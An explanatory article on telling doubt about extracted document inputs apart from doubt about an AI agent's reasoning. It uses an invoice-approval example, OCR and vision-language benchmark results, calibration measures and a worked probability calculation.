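# Separating input uncertainty from reasoning uncertainty in AI agents that act on extracted documents

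## What is the difference between doubting an input and doubting an inference?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools and acting on what they return. Agents that handle paperwork usually work from the output of an earlier step rather than from the original page. That step has turned the page into text or searched a collection for passages that look relevant. Extraction means turning a document, image or recording into text or named values that a program can use. A field is one of these named values, such as an invoice total.

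An agent pays supplier invoices for a company whose policy requires a manager's approval above $5,000. A scanned invoice shows a total of $8,400, but the first digit is smudged and the extraction step records 3,400. The agent finds that this is below the limit and pays. In a second case, the extraction step correctly records 8,400, but the agent notices that the invoice covers two months, applies the limit to the monthly figure of $4,200 and pays, although the policy contains nothing about months.

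In both runs, the agent breaks the policy by paying an invoice without asking for the manager's approval it needed, but the two errors need different repairs. To catch the misreading, someone has to look at the page again. Checking the agent's steps would not reveal it, since 3,400 is less than 5,000. The misapplied rule is visible in the agent's steps, and a better scan would not fix it. Because 3,400 is an ordinary total, the misreading is also a silent error, a wrong extraction that looks like a correct one and carries no warning.

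Input uncertainty, sometimes called perception uncertainty, is doubt about whether the extracted or retrieved content matches the source and includes what the task needs. Reasoning uncertainty is doubt about whether the conclusion is right, assuming the inputs are right. An agent can be fully justified in being certain that 3,400 is under the limit while having good reason to doubt that 3,400 is the figure in the source (a later section puts probabilities on this case). A single confidence figure for "pay without approval" mixes the two. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) makes the same criticism of the usual practice of training models that read images to report one score.

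### How the inputs reach the agent

Optical character recognition (OCR) converts an image of text into text. A typical OCR program finds the lines on a page, proposes characters or words for each segment, and scores each proposal. Its output is a file separate from the agent, so anyone can compare it with the page and count the differences.

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and writes text. Developers now often use one instead of OCR, and may ask it for an invoice's total or directly ask whether the invoice needs approval. Reading and reasoning then happen inside one model, and there is no transcript to check unless someone asks for one. If part of the invoice is smudged, a VLM can also fill in whatever usually appears there. Xiao and colleagues warn that such patterns, learned from text, can mask the model's uncertainty about the image.

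Retrieval means finding the passages in a collection that a model will then use to answer a question. Usually, a program cuts the documents into passages, scores each by its similarity to the question, and gives the model the top few. A high score is evidence that a passage is on the subject, but not that the retrieved passages contain enough to answer the question.

Suppose the company's policy has an appendix that requires approval for the first invoice from any new supplier, whatever the amount. An invoice for $3,400 arrives from a new supplier. The extracted amount is correct, but the search retrieves the $5,000 rule without the appendix, and the agent pays. The agent's conclusion followed from the accurate text it had, and if the appendix were added to its inputs with nothing else changed, it would make the right decision. This suggests that the fault was in the input, even though a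 careful clerk would have wondered about exceptions. That is why the definition of input uncertainty requires completeness as well as accuracy. If the retrieved rule had ended "subject to Appendix B" and the agent had not looked for the appendix, it would have reasoned badly as well.

Researchers who classify VLM errors have drawn a similar line. *Lost in Perception* (Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues, 2026) draws it "at identification versus derivation" and counts the omission of a relevant item as a perception error. The paper also reports a version of the test above, in which five models tried physics and geometry problems from the original diagram and then from a human-written description. Given the descriptions, Gemini-2.5 Flash solved 61 percent of the physics problems it had got wrong from the diagram, while LLaMA-4 Maverick solved 7 percent of those it had got wrong. These rates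 probably overstate somewhat how often misreading caused the failures, because a second attempt will get some answers right by luck. The boundary is also open to dispute, because the paper's perception category includes wrong accounts of the physics that a diagram depicts, which another grader could well classify as reasoning errors.

The measured shares of perception and reasoning errors depend heavily on how a study classifies mistakes, so the perception shares from the three studies below are not comparable. *DataVista* (2026), a test of how well models understand videos that present data, sorted 120 wrong answers from Gemini-3.1-Pro into 47.5 percent perception errors, 42.5 percent reasoning errors and 10 percent misunderstood instructions. The grading instructions in *Seeing with You* (2026) assign an answer to perception whenever misread or missing visual information caused the later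 mistakes, "even if reasoning also fails", so all such mixed cases count as perception errors. *MMErroR* (2026) avoids mixed cases by using only chains of reasoning that contain exactly one error, and it separates misused knowledge and misunderstood questions from reasoning errors.

Giving each wrong answer a single label can also hide a reasoning error behind a misreading. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) reports that improving the perception stage on a set of abstract puzzles eliminated many perception errors but turned others into reasoning errors. Similarly, an agent that misreads the total might still have divided it by two months if it had read it correctly.

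### Doubts about the document and about the request

Input uncertainty, as defined here, is doubt about whether the extracted text matches the page, not whether the page is true. Suppose a supplier bills for twelve chairs and delivers ten. An extraction step that copies "12" from the invoice has made no mistake, and rescanning won't reveal the discrepancy; someone has to find the delivery note or count the chairs. Similarly, an agent with a perfect transcript of a forged invoice has no input uncertainty.

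The request can be unclear as well. "Deal with this invoice" might mean pay it, file it or check it against the order. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has an agent report two numbers at each step: its confidence that the chosen action moves the task forward, and its doubt about whether the user has fully specified the goal. An agent choosing among many similar products should be cautious, but if the request is for "a shirt" with no size or colour, it should ask the user. On a household-task benchmark in which half of the tasks lacked necessary details, the two-number agent's F1, a score lowered by both missed and needless questions, was on average 73 percent higher than that of an agent with one confidence number. Some of the gain may come from a fixed rule that made the two-number agent ask once its doubt about the request passed a threshold.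 Neither number measures whether the agent's inputs are faithful to their source.

More general schemes for agents come closer to measuring input uncertainty but don't fully capture it. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) splits the total uncertainty of an agent's run into a part for the initial query and task and, at every step, a part for the agent's action and a part for the observation returned by a tool or a user. It usually measures uncertainty by entropy, which is high when many outcomes are about equally likely and zero when one is certain. But an observation can be predictable and wrong. If an OCR program misreads the same smudge as a 3 every time, the observation has zero entropy, and the total is still off by $5,000. The paper acknowledges that an agent facing unreliable evidence may need an explicit model of its trust in tool outputs, retrieval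 and facts from users.

### The older division into noise and ignorance

Statisticians and engineers have long used a different division, between aleatoric uncertainty, which is noise or chance in the data, and epistemic uncertainty, which is lack of knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) contrasts a coin toss with an unfamiliar word. Nobody can do better than even odds when predicting the toss. Someone who does not know whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail may also give even odds, but a dictionary would remove that uncertainty.

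A standard formula makes the division exact. Let θ stand for one of several models that all fit the training data, x for the input and y for the answer. Then

H[p(y | x)] = E[H[p(y | x, θ)]] + I(y; θ | x)

The left side is the entropy of the prediction after averaging over the models. The first term on the right, the average entropy of the individual models, is the aleatoric part. The second, the mutual information between the answer and the choice of model, is the epistemic part and measures how much the models disagree. With two equally plausible models reading the smudged digit, if each gives even odds on 3 and 8, the total is one bit, all of it aleatoric. If one model puts all its probability on 3 and the other puts all of its probability on 8, the average is still even odds and the total is still one bit, but all of it is epistemic. The formula needs a spread of models, and a deployed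 system normally has only one model. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that with a single model the epistemic term falls to zero, and all the remaining uncertainty counts as noise, even where it comes from the model's lack of knowledge.

Input uncertainty and reasoning uncertainty can each come from noise or from ignorance, and the invoice agent can encounter all four combinations.

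| | Noise in the material at hand | Lack of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| **Input** | A smudge that fits a 3 and an 8 equally well | A reading model that has never met a supplier's unusual typeface |
| **Reasoning** | A policy that leaves borderline cases to the manager's discretion, on which managers differ | An agent that does not know whether tax counts towards the limit |

*Defining Uncertainty* (Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, 2003) makes a similar separation for the models that governments use in policy analysis. It classifies an uncertainty by its location, such as the model's inputs or structure, and also by its nature, which is either ignorance or inherent variability. Doubt about an input and doubt about an inference differ in location.

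The smudge also shows that the older labels are unstable. If the ink in a scan fits both digits equally well, no amount of training will settle which one it is, so the doubt is aleatoric. But a clerk can remove that doubt by scanning the paper again at a higher resolution. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out more generally that two classes can overlap when a model has one feature and separate completely when it has a second, so what counts as noise depends on the setting. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009), which is about engineering reliability, calls an uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a possibility of reducing it and aleatory if not. By that test, the smudge's category depends on whether anyone kept the paper. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) observes that some physical noise, such as the timing of radioactive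 decay, would remain under any better model, but nothing on an invoice is noise of that kind.

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the old division fits interactive agents badly. They begin with the definitions, listing seven schools of thought whose principles conflict. For example, a learner may have narrowed the probability of a yes-or-no outcome to either exactly 0 or exactly 1. The two confident readers of the smudge are in the same position. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between plausible models must say the uncertainty here is at its maximum. Those who define it by how many plausible models remain must say it is close to its minimum, because only two are left. A third group would say it depends on how close the input is to the training data.

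Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which estimates of the two uncertainties had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. With correlations that high, the second estimate adds little information to the first.

The argument most relevant to agents is that the same doubt can change labels during a conversation. Given only the information a chatbot has so far, its remaining doubt is irreducible, hence aleatoric. But the chatbot can ask another question or look something up, so the same doubt at the same moment is also reducible, hence epistemic. It stays epistemic until the chatbot decides to stop asking, and becomes epistemic again if the chatbot thinks of a new question. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the label depends more on somebody's intention than on a fact about the case. They would focus on detecting what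 a user has left out, asking for it, and explaining in words what doubt remains. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) uses decision theory to reach a related conclusion, that researchers want to express more quantities than two terms can cover.

Kirchhof and colleagues would keep the terms, which they still find useful in training, for instance to choose which examples to label next. They also concede that plain numbers work better than explanations when the recipient is another program, because a program can apply a threshold to a number. In much document processing, the recipient is another program.

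The critique's argument about time does not apply to the division between input and reasoning, because that division does not depend on which uncertainty someone could reduce. The field either matches the page or it doesn't, and the rescan doesn't change that. The finding about correlated estimates is more worrying. Two quantities can be defined separately while the available measurements of them are correlated, and no definition can rule that out for reading and reasoning.

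### What makes a confidence score good

Developers can get confidence scores from a language model in several ways. They can ask the model to state a probability in words, which is called verbalized confidence. Where the provider allows it, they can read the token probability, which is the probability the model gave to each piece of text it wrote (its logarithm is the logprob). They can also run the model repeatedly and measure the share of samples that give the same answer, which is called self-consistency. Oh and colleagues find a weakness in each method for agents: most frontier models do not consistently provide token probabilities, repeated runs cost too much over long tasks, and verbalized confidence has no theoretical grounding. Self-consistency also measures only whether samples agree, so ten samples can agree on 3,400 even if that figure is wrong.

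Scores are calibrated if they match how often items are correct, so that 80 percent of the items scored 0.8 are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far scores are from this. Items are grouped into bins by score, and ECE is the average gap between each bin's mean score and its share of correct items, weighted by the number of items in the bin. The Brier score is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct item and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct item has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so random scoring gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1.

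These measures can give completely different results. Lin and colleagues note that a constant score equal to the overall success rate is perfectly calibrated but can't be used to tell which items are wrong. Suppose the extraction step got eight of ten invoice totals right. Two ways of scoring those totals show this case and its opposite.

| | Flat score | Inflated score |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the eight correct totals | 0.80 | 0.99 |
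| Score on the two wrong totals | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| ECE, ten equal-width bins | 0 | 0.182 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.181 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

The flat score correctly forecasts that eight in ten totals are right, but it is useless for finding the two wrong ones. The inflated score gives those two 95 percent confidence, but it ranks every correct total above them. A company that accepts only totals scored above 0.97 would send exactly the two misread invoices to a person, which is called escalation. Its coverage, the share of items accepted without review, would be 80 percent, and its selective risk, the error rate among those accepted, would be zero. With the flat score, the company can only accept everything, at a selective risk of 20 percent, or accept nothing. The flat score still does better on both ECE and the Brier score.

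The inflated score is also easier to repair. With enough labelled readings, an analyst can learn that a reading this system scores at 0.95 is probably wrong, and rescale the scores accordingly. Rescaling doesn't help the flat score, because any function of a constant is a constant. ECE also depends on how the scores are binned. If 0.95 and 0.99 fall into separate bins, the inflated score's ECE rises from 0.182 to 0.198, although no score has changed.

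All of these measures require someone to mark each item right or wrong, and how they do so depends on which doubt they are testing. For input uncertainty, the reviewer compares the field with the page. For reasoning uncertainty, the reviewer has to correct the fields, run the agent again and judge the new decision, much as Jaiswal and colleagues did with their human-written descriptions. Judging only the final decision on the original inputs doesn't cleanly measure either doubt. For example, if the extraction step had turned $8,400 into $8,900, the field would have been wrong, but the decision to ask the manager would still have been right.

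## How often do document readers and retrieval systems get it wrong, and how do they fail?

The best current systems misread only a few words in a thousand on a clean page of printed English, but current systems can lose or change much of the content of a photographed page, a long register or an old manuscript. Published scores obscure this difference because one benchmark counts characters, another counts words or values, and a third averages several measures into one number. An agent that pays invoices needs the whole value to be correct.

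### From characters to fields

Suppose a program reads each character correctly 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent. It reads a ten-digit account number correctly with probability 0.99^10, or about 0.904, so roughly one number in ten contains a mistake. If a page holds twenty such numbers, the program gets all of them right only about 13 percent of the time. To read 99 percent of ten-digit numbers correctly, it would need to get about 99.9 percent of characters right.

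Real errors are not independent, since a smudge usually covers neighbouring digits, so fewer numbers contain an error than an estimate assuming independence would predict. If one digit in a hundred is wrong, the share of ten-digit numbers with an error ranges from one in a hundred, when the wrong digits are all grouped together, to one in ten, when each falls in a different number. The independent estimate is close to that upper limit, so it is a sensible cautious guess when a supplier publishes only a character error rate.

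*Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) defines the three main measures in OmniDocBench, a common test of page reading with 1,651 pages. Text edit distance is the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct the output, as a fraction of the text's length. The formula score compares images of the predicted and correct formulas character by character. The table score, TEDS, measures how similar two tables are in structure and cell text. The overall score is the average of the three, with the edit distance converted to an accuracy. Text edit distance is averaged over pages, as *P2TPO* (2026) explains, so a page with little text counts as much as a dense one.

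None of these is the share of fields that a program got right. Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ParseBench-2*, point out that a wrong digit can barely affect the score of a long page, while some metrics penalize a table for different markup even when its values are unchanged. Their benchmark, from the document-software company LlamaIndex, limits a page's score according to the severity of its errors. Changing 1,250 to 1,350 should lower the score by at least ten points out of 100 however long the page is, and dropping the comma should not lower it at all. Across 4,317 pages, the best document parser scored 90.1 and the best vision model reading the page images directly scored 85.7. An average of 90 could mean one misleading change on every page, or perfect pages mixed with a few very bad ones, so a buyer still needs the list of detected errors that accompanies the score.

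### Clean pages and damaged pages

The clearest figures for clean print come from *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) turned web text into page images, so they knew exactly what each page contained. On ordinary English pages, the word error rate (which counts wrong, missing and extra words) was 0.14 percent for LightOnOCR-2-1B, a small VLM built for OCR, and 0.34 percent for Gemini-3-Flash. It was 0.31 percent for Tesseract, a traditional OCR program. Korean was much harder, with error rates of 4.0 percent for the best system, olmOCR-2-7B, and 40 percent for Tesseract.

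Small specialized VLMs now lead on OmniDocBench, whose pages have more varied layouts. *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) reports scores of 96.87 for TeleOCR and 96.83 for Xiaomi's own system. In *OvisOCR3 Technical Report*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) report 96.74 for their model and 93.7 for the best general-purpose models they compared, including Qwen3.8-Max. These are developers' own reports, and the leading scores are too close for the differences to mean much.

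PureDocBench uses the same scoring program and gives much lower figures. It shows each of 1,475 pages in a clean version, a digitally degraded version and a physically recaptured version. Xia and colleagues list these scores, among others:

| System | Clean | Digitally degraded | Recaptured |
|---|---|---|---|
| OvisOCR3 | 85.9 | 83.0 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 83.3 | 81.8 | 76.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.0 | 72.9 | 75.3 |
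| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 80.0 | 79.1 | 75.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.2 | 71.7 | 61.6 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 70.5 | 65.0 | 60.8 |

PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, a specialized model, scored 96.3 on OmniDocBench but about 26 points lower on PureDocBench's clean pages. Qwen3.8-Max dropped about 10 points. The larger drop suggests that some specialized models score well on OmniDocBench partly because they were tuned for that kind of page. Newer general-purpose models have come out since these tests, so the table probably understates what the best of them can do.

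A good score on clean pages is also a poor guide to accuracy on photographs. On OmniDocBench, GLM-OCR and Logics-Parsing-v2 have almost the same text edit distance, 0.044 and 0.041. On Wild-OmniDocBench, which consists of real camera captures of pages from an earlier version of the test, *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* gives 0.151 for GLM-OCR and 0.403 for Logics-Parsing-v2, which means the latter gets roughly 40 percent of the text wrong.

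OCRBench v2 has 10,000 questions in English and Chinese. Its English score averages eight categories, which range from recognizing text to doing calculations with what the image shows. In Xia and colleagues' comparison, which included no large general-purpose model, OvisOCR3 came first with 65.9 in English and 61.3 in Chinese. In English, it scored 87.7 for extracting relationships, 76.9 for recognizing text and 34.6 for mathematical calculation. The overall score therefore mixes misreading with bad reasoning and can't be used to set an agent's input uncertainty.

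### Long documents and missing content

*ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to counting fields. It tested 14 systems on 370 business documents, each with a list of values to extract, and scored exact matches after tidying up dates and spaces. Its measure, F1, combines the share of returned values that are right with the share of expected values the system found. The systems include coding agents, which can open the file, write programs to read it and check the result. LlamaExtract is a commercial extraction service.

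| Documents | LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | Codex with GPT-5.5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 pages | 96.6 | 95.7 | 90.1 | 87.9 |
| 11 to 50 pages | 93.3 | 91.2 | 79.2 | 69.8 |
| More than 50 pages | 94.4 | 78.9 | 88.1 | 27.9 |
| Scanned pages | 93.9 | 93.4 | 74.2 | 71.1 |
| Handwriting | 93.8 | 93.6 | 74.7 | 74.2 |
| Tables with merged headers | 94.5 | 95.0 | 94.0 | 80.2 |
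| Tables of over 1,000 rows | 95.9 | 78.9 | 87.8 | 1.5 |

The study's results call for caution because LlamaIndex, whose researchers built the benchmark, also makes LlamaExtract. For many real documents, the researchers also treated a value as correct when several extraction systems agreed on it, so an error shared by all of those systems would count as a right answer. The pattern across the rows is probably more trustworthy than the ranking. Handwriting can be harder still in a script that general models cover less well. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records* (Munim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports about 80 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and over 95 percent for a small model trained on such records.

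Most of the loss on long documents comes from dropped records rather than misread values. Gemini 3.5 Flash reads the first part of a long table and stops. Confidence scores for individual fields can't flag a missing row, because it has no fields to score. An agent could receive a list of creditors in which every value is correct and has a high score, but half of the creditors are missing. Someone has to check the output as a whole, for example by comparing the sum of the extracted rows with the total printed at the bottom of the table.

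In Contextual AI's *ExtractBench* (2026), an unrelated benchmark with the same name, the amount of output a task required predicted failure better than the length of the input did. The models it tested produced no valid output on financial reports with 369 fields, but a program can detect that failure immediately. On dense forms, Zhang and colleagues say the characteristic error is inventing values for blank fields, which is the opposite of dropping rows.

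Some of their tasks resemble retrieval within a single document, because the system has to find a few facts among many plausible candidates in a long text. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 91.7 on these tasks, Gemini 3.5 Flash 87.9 and GPT-5.4 Nano 74.0. A typical mistake is to return the wrong candidate, such as the date of an amendment instead of the date of the contract. A reviewer who searches the document for that date will find an exact match and may well approve the answer.

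The usual measure of a search across a whole collection is recall, the share of the needed passages that the search returns. As with character accuracy, the chance of getting everything right falls as more items are needed. The decision in the invoice example depends on two passages, the $5,000 rule and the appendix about new suppliers. If the search finds each of them 90 percent of the time, independently, the agent has both 81 percent of the time. Misread text lowers recall further. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) reports a drop of about 22 percentage points on extremely long or wide pages.

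Extracted values are also often hard to trace to their source. The general VLMs and coding agents that Zhang and colleagues tested returned no location for a value unless the user added a separate step. The best commercial service scored 84.9 for giving the right value with the right page, and 46.4 for giving it with the right place on the page. A reviewer who has only the page number still has to search among similar figures.

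### Errors that look right

Machines were silently substituting digits before language models existed. In 2013, the German computer scientist David Kriesel scanned a building plan on a Xerox office machine and found that the copy gave the same area, 14.13 square metres, for three rooms of different sizes. To save space, the machine stored one small image of a symbol and reused it wherever another patch of the page looked similar enough, without using text recognition. The wrong digits were therefore sharp and well aligned. Kriesel published the finding and Xerox issued a software fix. Checking an extracted field against such a scan would not have revealed the error, because the correct number appeared only on the paper original.

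Traditional OCR mostly recognizes shapes and makes little use of what the text is likely to contain. When it misreads a word, it often produces a string such as "invo1ce", which a spell-checker can flag. A spell-checker doesn't catch misread digits, since an 8 that becomes a 3 leaves another valid number. With VLMs, errors in words and names can also escape a spell-checker, because a VLM may write a likely word in place of the printed one.

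Lee and colleagues built a benchmark called FaithC4 to measure whether systems copy the text on a page exactly or correct it. They took 1,455 passages of web text (500 in English, 500 in Chinese and 455 in Korean), altered about 5 percent of the characters in each and rendered the result as a sharp, legible page. In one version they scrambled the inner letters of some words, so that "standard" became "sdanartd". In another they replaced letters with similar-looking ones ("stsndord"), and in a third with random ones ("xkpmewqi"). They left out the scrambled version for Chinese because it has no spaces between words. The altered text was the correct answer, so restoring the original word counted as an error.

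The test covered 15 systems: eight general-purpose VLMs, five VLMs specialized for OCR and two traditional OCR programs. The only instruction to the general-purpose models was to extract all the text. The word error rate rose from its level on the unaltered English pages by less than 0.8 percentage points for traditional OCR, by up to 3.4 for the specialized models and by up to 6.9 for the general-purpose ones.

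Lee and colleagues then sorted the errors on scrambled English words into ordinary misreadings and cases where the system had restored the original word. The restored share ran from 0 percent for Gemini-3-Flash and both traditional programs to 58.6 percent for olmOCR-2-7B. These figures are shares of the errors, since each system's categories add up to 100 percent and none covers correct readings, although the paper's text describes them as shares of all altered words. olmOCR-2-7B got only 4.8 percent of the scrambled words wrong. The third column below multiplies each system's error rate by its restored share to give the share of all scrambled words it restored.

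| System | Scrambled words read wrongly | Share of those errors that restored the original | Scrambled words rewritten | Error rate on an unaltered page | Error rate on the unaltered words of a scrambled page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | 0.7% | 0% | 0% | 0.40% | 0.57% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.6% | 0% | 0% | 0.35% | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.4% | 24.0% | 0.8% | 0.73% | 2.45% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.0% | 27.4% | 0.8% | 0.35% | 2.18% |
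| Qwen3-VL-4B | 4.0% | 31.3% | 1.2% | 0.40% | 2.93% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.8% | 58.6% | 2.8% | 0.42% | 3.76% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.4% | 46.4% | 4.8% | 1.34% | 7.89% |

Rewriting is therefore much rarer than the headline figure suggests. Even the worst systems rewrite only a few of every hundred scrambled words. These errors are still the most troublesome kind, because a restored word looks exactly like a correct one.

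The last two columns may matter more in practice. Scrambling some words made the systems misread more of the unscrambled words too. Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on the unscrambled words was about seven times its rate on an unaltered page, and olmOCR-2-7B's was about nine times. An average English page in the test had about 600 words, of which 44 were scrambled. At these rates, Qwen3-VL-4B would make about two errors on the scrambled words and sixteen on the rest. Uncertainty about a field therefore can't depend only on how clearly that field is printed, because typing errors elsewhere on the page can make the system more likely to misread it.

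Gemini-3-Flash is the important exception. None of its errors on scrambled English words restored the original, and its English word error rate rose by at most 0.23 points under any alteration, about as little as for traditional OCR. This is unexpected on Lee and colleagues' account, which attributes rewriting to the strength of a model's expectations about language and so implies that a capable general-purpose model should be among the most prone to it. Altered text did affect Gemini-3-Flash more in Korean, where its error rate rose by 1.3 to 2.1 points, but the English results show that a general VLM can transcribe improbable text faithfully. They also show that a test on clean pages can miss large differences between models. Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.5-4B had the same error rate on unaltered pages, but on scrambled pages Qwen3.5-4B misread the untouched words five times as often.

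The reason for the exception is unknown, because the study examined the internal workings of only one model, Qwen3-VL-4B. Lee and colleagues highlighted one word on a page, asked the model to read it and compared its internal activity for the altered and original versions of the word. Of twenty rewritings of scrambled words, nineteen were among the quarter of cases where the alteration had changed final-layer activity least. The model put more attention weight on altered words than on the originals, so it had not simply overlooked them. It rewrote 8 to 10 percent of the scrambled words of four to six letters and none of those with eight or more. It never restored a word whose letters were random, presumably because the string contained no clue to the original.

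Telling two Qwen models to transcribe everything exactly as it appeared, without corrections, cut the extra errors on altered text by roughly 30 to 50 percent but slightly raised the error rate on clean pages. Larger versions of the same models read clean pages better but were about as sensitive to altered text as the 4-billion-parameter versions.

FaithC4 left numbers unaltered, so it does not measure how often a VLM changes an invoice total. A further test comes closer, using 150 real product documents from which systems had to extract ten-character product codes such as B0CNSR37BD. The codes have no meaning that would help a model guess them. Five small VLMs working directly from the page images had a median F1 of 68.6 percent, while pipelines that first transcribed the page had a median of 93.5 percent. This comparison favors the pipelines, because they used a much stronger model, Claude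 Sonnet 4.5, to extract the codes from the transcripts. All the pipelines shared that extraction step, so the spread in their scores, from 74.5 to 99.1 percent, came from the choice of OCR system alone.

### Microfilm and manuscripts

Artificial scrambling allows a clean experiment, but few real documents look like that. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) tested OCR programs and VLMs in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, using 175 microfilmed pages, mostly typewritten, from the archives of the Uruguayan dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. Because the archive is sensitive, they used only models they could run on their own machines. The best, Qwen 3.6 with reasoning on, got 1.7 percent of characters wrong on the median page, compared with 11.9 percent for Tesseract.

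Qwen's mean error was 11.2 percent, far above its median, because it failed badly on a minority of pages. DocTR, a traditional program with a median of 5.7 percent, had a slightly lower mean, at 10.2 percent. An archive that wants most pages nearly perfect would choose Qwen, but it would need a way to find the pages where Qwen failed badly.

Some of those collapses are easy to spot. The models skipped whole blocks of text or repeated the same characters, often after a row of dots. Other errors were harder to spot. Some models corrected misspellings in the original, and did so inconsistently. Qwen, for example, fixed "avejas" but left "permamentes". Several replaced one person's name or one country with another, usually where the print was legible. In lists of names, some added people who were not on the page. An invented name is among the most serious errors for a human-rights archive, but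 it hardly changes the character error rate.

Gardella and colleagues told the models that took free-form instructions to write "[ilegible]" for unreadable text and not to invent anything. Given a patch with no recoverable text, most of the VLMs they show still wrote plausible words, and different models wrote different ones. This suggests that comparing two models' outputs could expose some inventions. The study gives examples of these errors but does not count them, so it provides no rate for invented names.

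In *When Do VLMs Help Arabic Manuscript OCR?*, Farazi, Alam and colleagues (2026) try to count each kind of error. On 1,334 lines from historical Arabic manuscripts, Tesseract and the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B had almost the same character error rate, 69 and 70 percent, but made different kinds of errors. Omitted text made up 48 percent of Tesseract's errors and 12 percent of Qwen's. Text that the researchers classed as hallucinated made up 0.1 percent of Tesseract's errors and 16 percent of Qwen's. Another 27 percent of Qwen's errors involved diacritics, the small marks that can change a word's pronunciation or meaning. Tesseract made few such errors, mainly because it left the marks out.

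The categories are rough because the study counted text as hallucinated only when the output was more than one and a half times as long as the correct line. A false name of the right length was counted as a substitution, so the true share of plausible inventions could be higher than 16 percent. But some of the overlong output was probably repetition rather than invention. The models are also small and no longer new. Still, the VLM tends to write something where the older program leaves a gap, as in the Uruguayan examples.

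Error rates varied widely with the kind of material. The better of Tesseract and the vision-language models had a character error rate of 4 percent on clean synthetic print, 19 percent on aged printed books and 41 percent on handwriting collected under controlled conditions. On students' essays, 28 percent of Qwen's outputs were long repetitive loops.

Farazi and colleagues also gave Qwen 16 page images of a manuscript and asked for its title, author, date and other details. With a simple request, Qwen filled in every field on every page, using pieces of the body text. When told to leave a field empty if the page gave no evidence for it, Qwen named an author on two pages and a date on none. The researchers had no expert answers to check these against, but the change suggests that the form of a request can create input errors, because a model given a list of fields tends to fill them.

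One remedy is to have a VLM correct the older program's draft with the image in view. This helped when the draft was noisy but readable: the error rate fell from 69 to 61 percent on the manuscript lines and from 19 to 16 percent on the aged books. On manuscripts in the Maghribi script, where Tesseract's draft was mostly misleading, the error rate rose from 64 to 76 percent. In one experiment, the researchers paired each manuscript line with the draft of a different line. Qwen's error rate was 82 percent with the wrong draft and 70 percent with no draft, although it had the correct image in both cases. So showing a VLM an OCR result and asking whether it is right does not produce an independent second reading.

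## How should doubt about an input change confidence in the conclusion?

When an agent is unsure what a page says, its confidence in a conclusion should be the average of its confidence under each possible reading, weighted by how probable that reading is. Calculating this average often shows that a doubtful field doesn't affect the decision. The average will be wrong if the agent counts the same evidence twice. Multiplying the confidence figures for many fields also gives a wrong answer if their errors are correlated.

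### The average over readings

Suppose an agent has drawn a conclusion from the most probable reading of a field. Exactly one of the possible readings matches the page, so the conclusion can be right in several separate ways, one for each reading that might be true. The probability of each way is the probability of that reading times the probability that the conclusion is right if that reading is true. Adding these up gives the law of total probability:

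P(right) = Σ P(r) × P(right | r)

Here r ranges over the possible readings. The first factor expresses input uncertainty. For the reading the agent used, the second factor expresses reasoning uncertainty, because it is conditional on that reading being correct. For any other reading, the second factor is the chance that the agent's conclusion is right despite the wrong reading.

An invoice has a smudged first digit, like the one in the first section. The reading program assigns a probability of 0.94 to a total of 3,200 and 0.06 to a total of 8,200. The agent has concluded from the 3,200 reading that the invoice needs no approval. It applies the approval rule correctly 97 percent of the time.

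| True total | Probability | Chance that "no approval needed" is right, limit 4,000 | The same, limit 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 8,200 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Weighted average | | 0.91 | 0.97 |

With a limit of 4,000, the agent's conclusion is right with probability 0.94 × 0.97, or about 0.91. The zero in the table excludes cases where two mistakes cancel out, for instance if the agent has also misunderstood the rule and an invoice for 8,200 needs no approval. Such cases could add at most 0.06 × 0.03, or 0.0018.

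The smudge roughly triples the chance of a wrong decision, from 3 percent to almost 9 percent. If the agent never misapplied the rule, confidence in the decision would rise only from 0.91 to 0.94, while a perfect reading would raise it to 0.97.

With a limit of 10,000, neither total needs approval, and confidence stays at 0.97. The smudge still matters for the payment, because 3,200 is the right amount with probability 0.94, whatever the approval limit is. An agent has to do the calculation separately for each action, since the same doubtful field can be harmless for one and risky for another.

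### Would another reading change the decision?

The two readings lead to different approval decisions only if the limit is at least 3,200 but below 8,200. Doubt about an input therefore matters only to the extent that plausible alternative readings would change the action.

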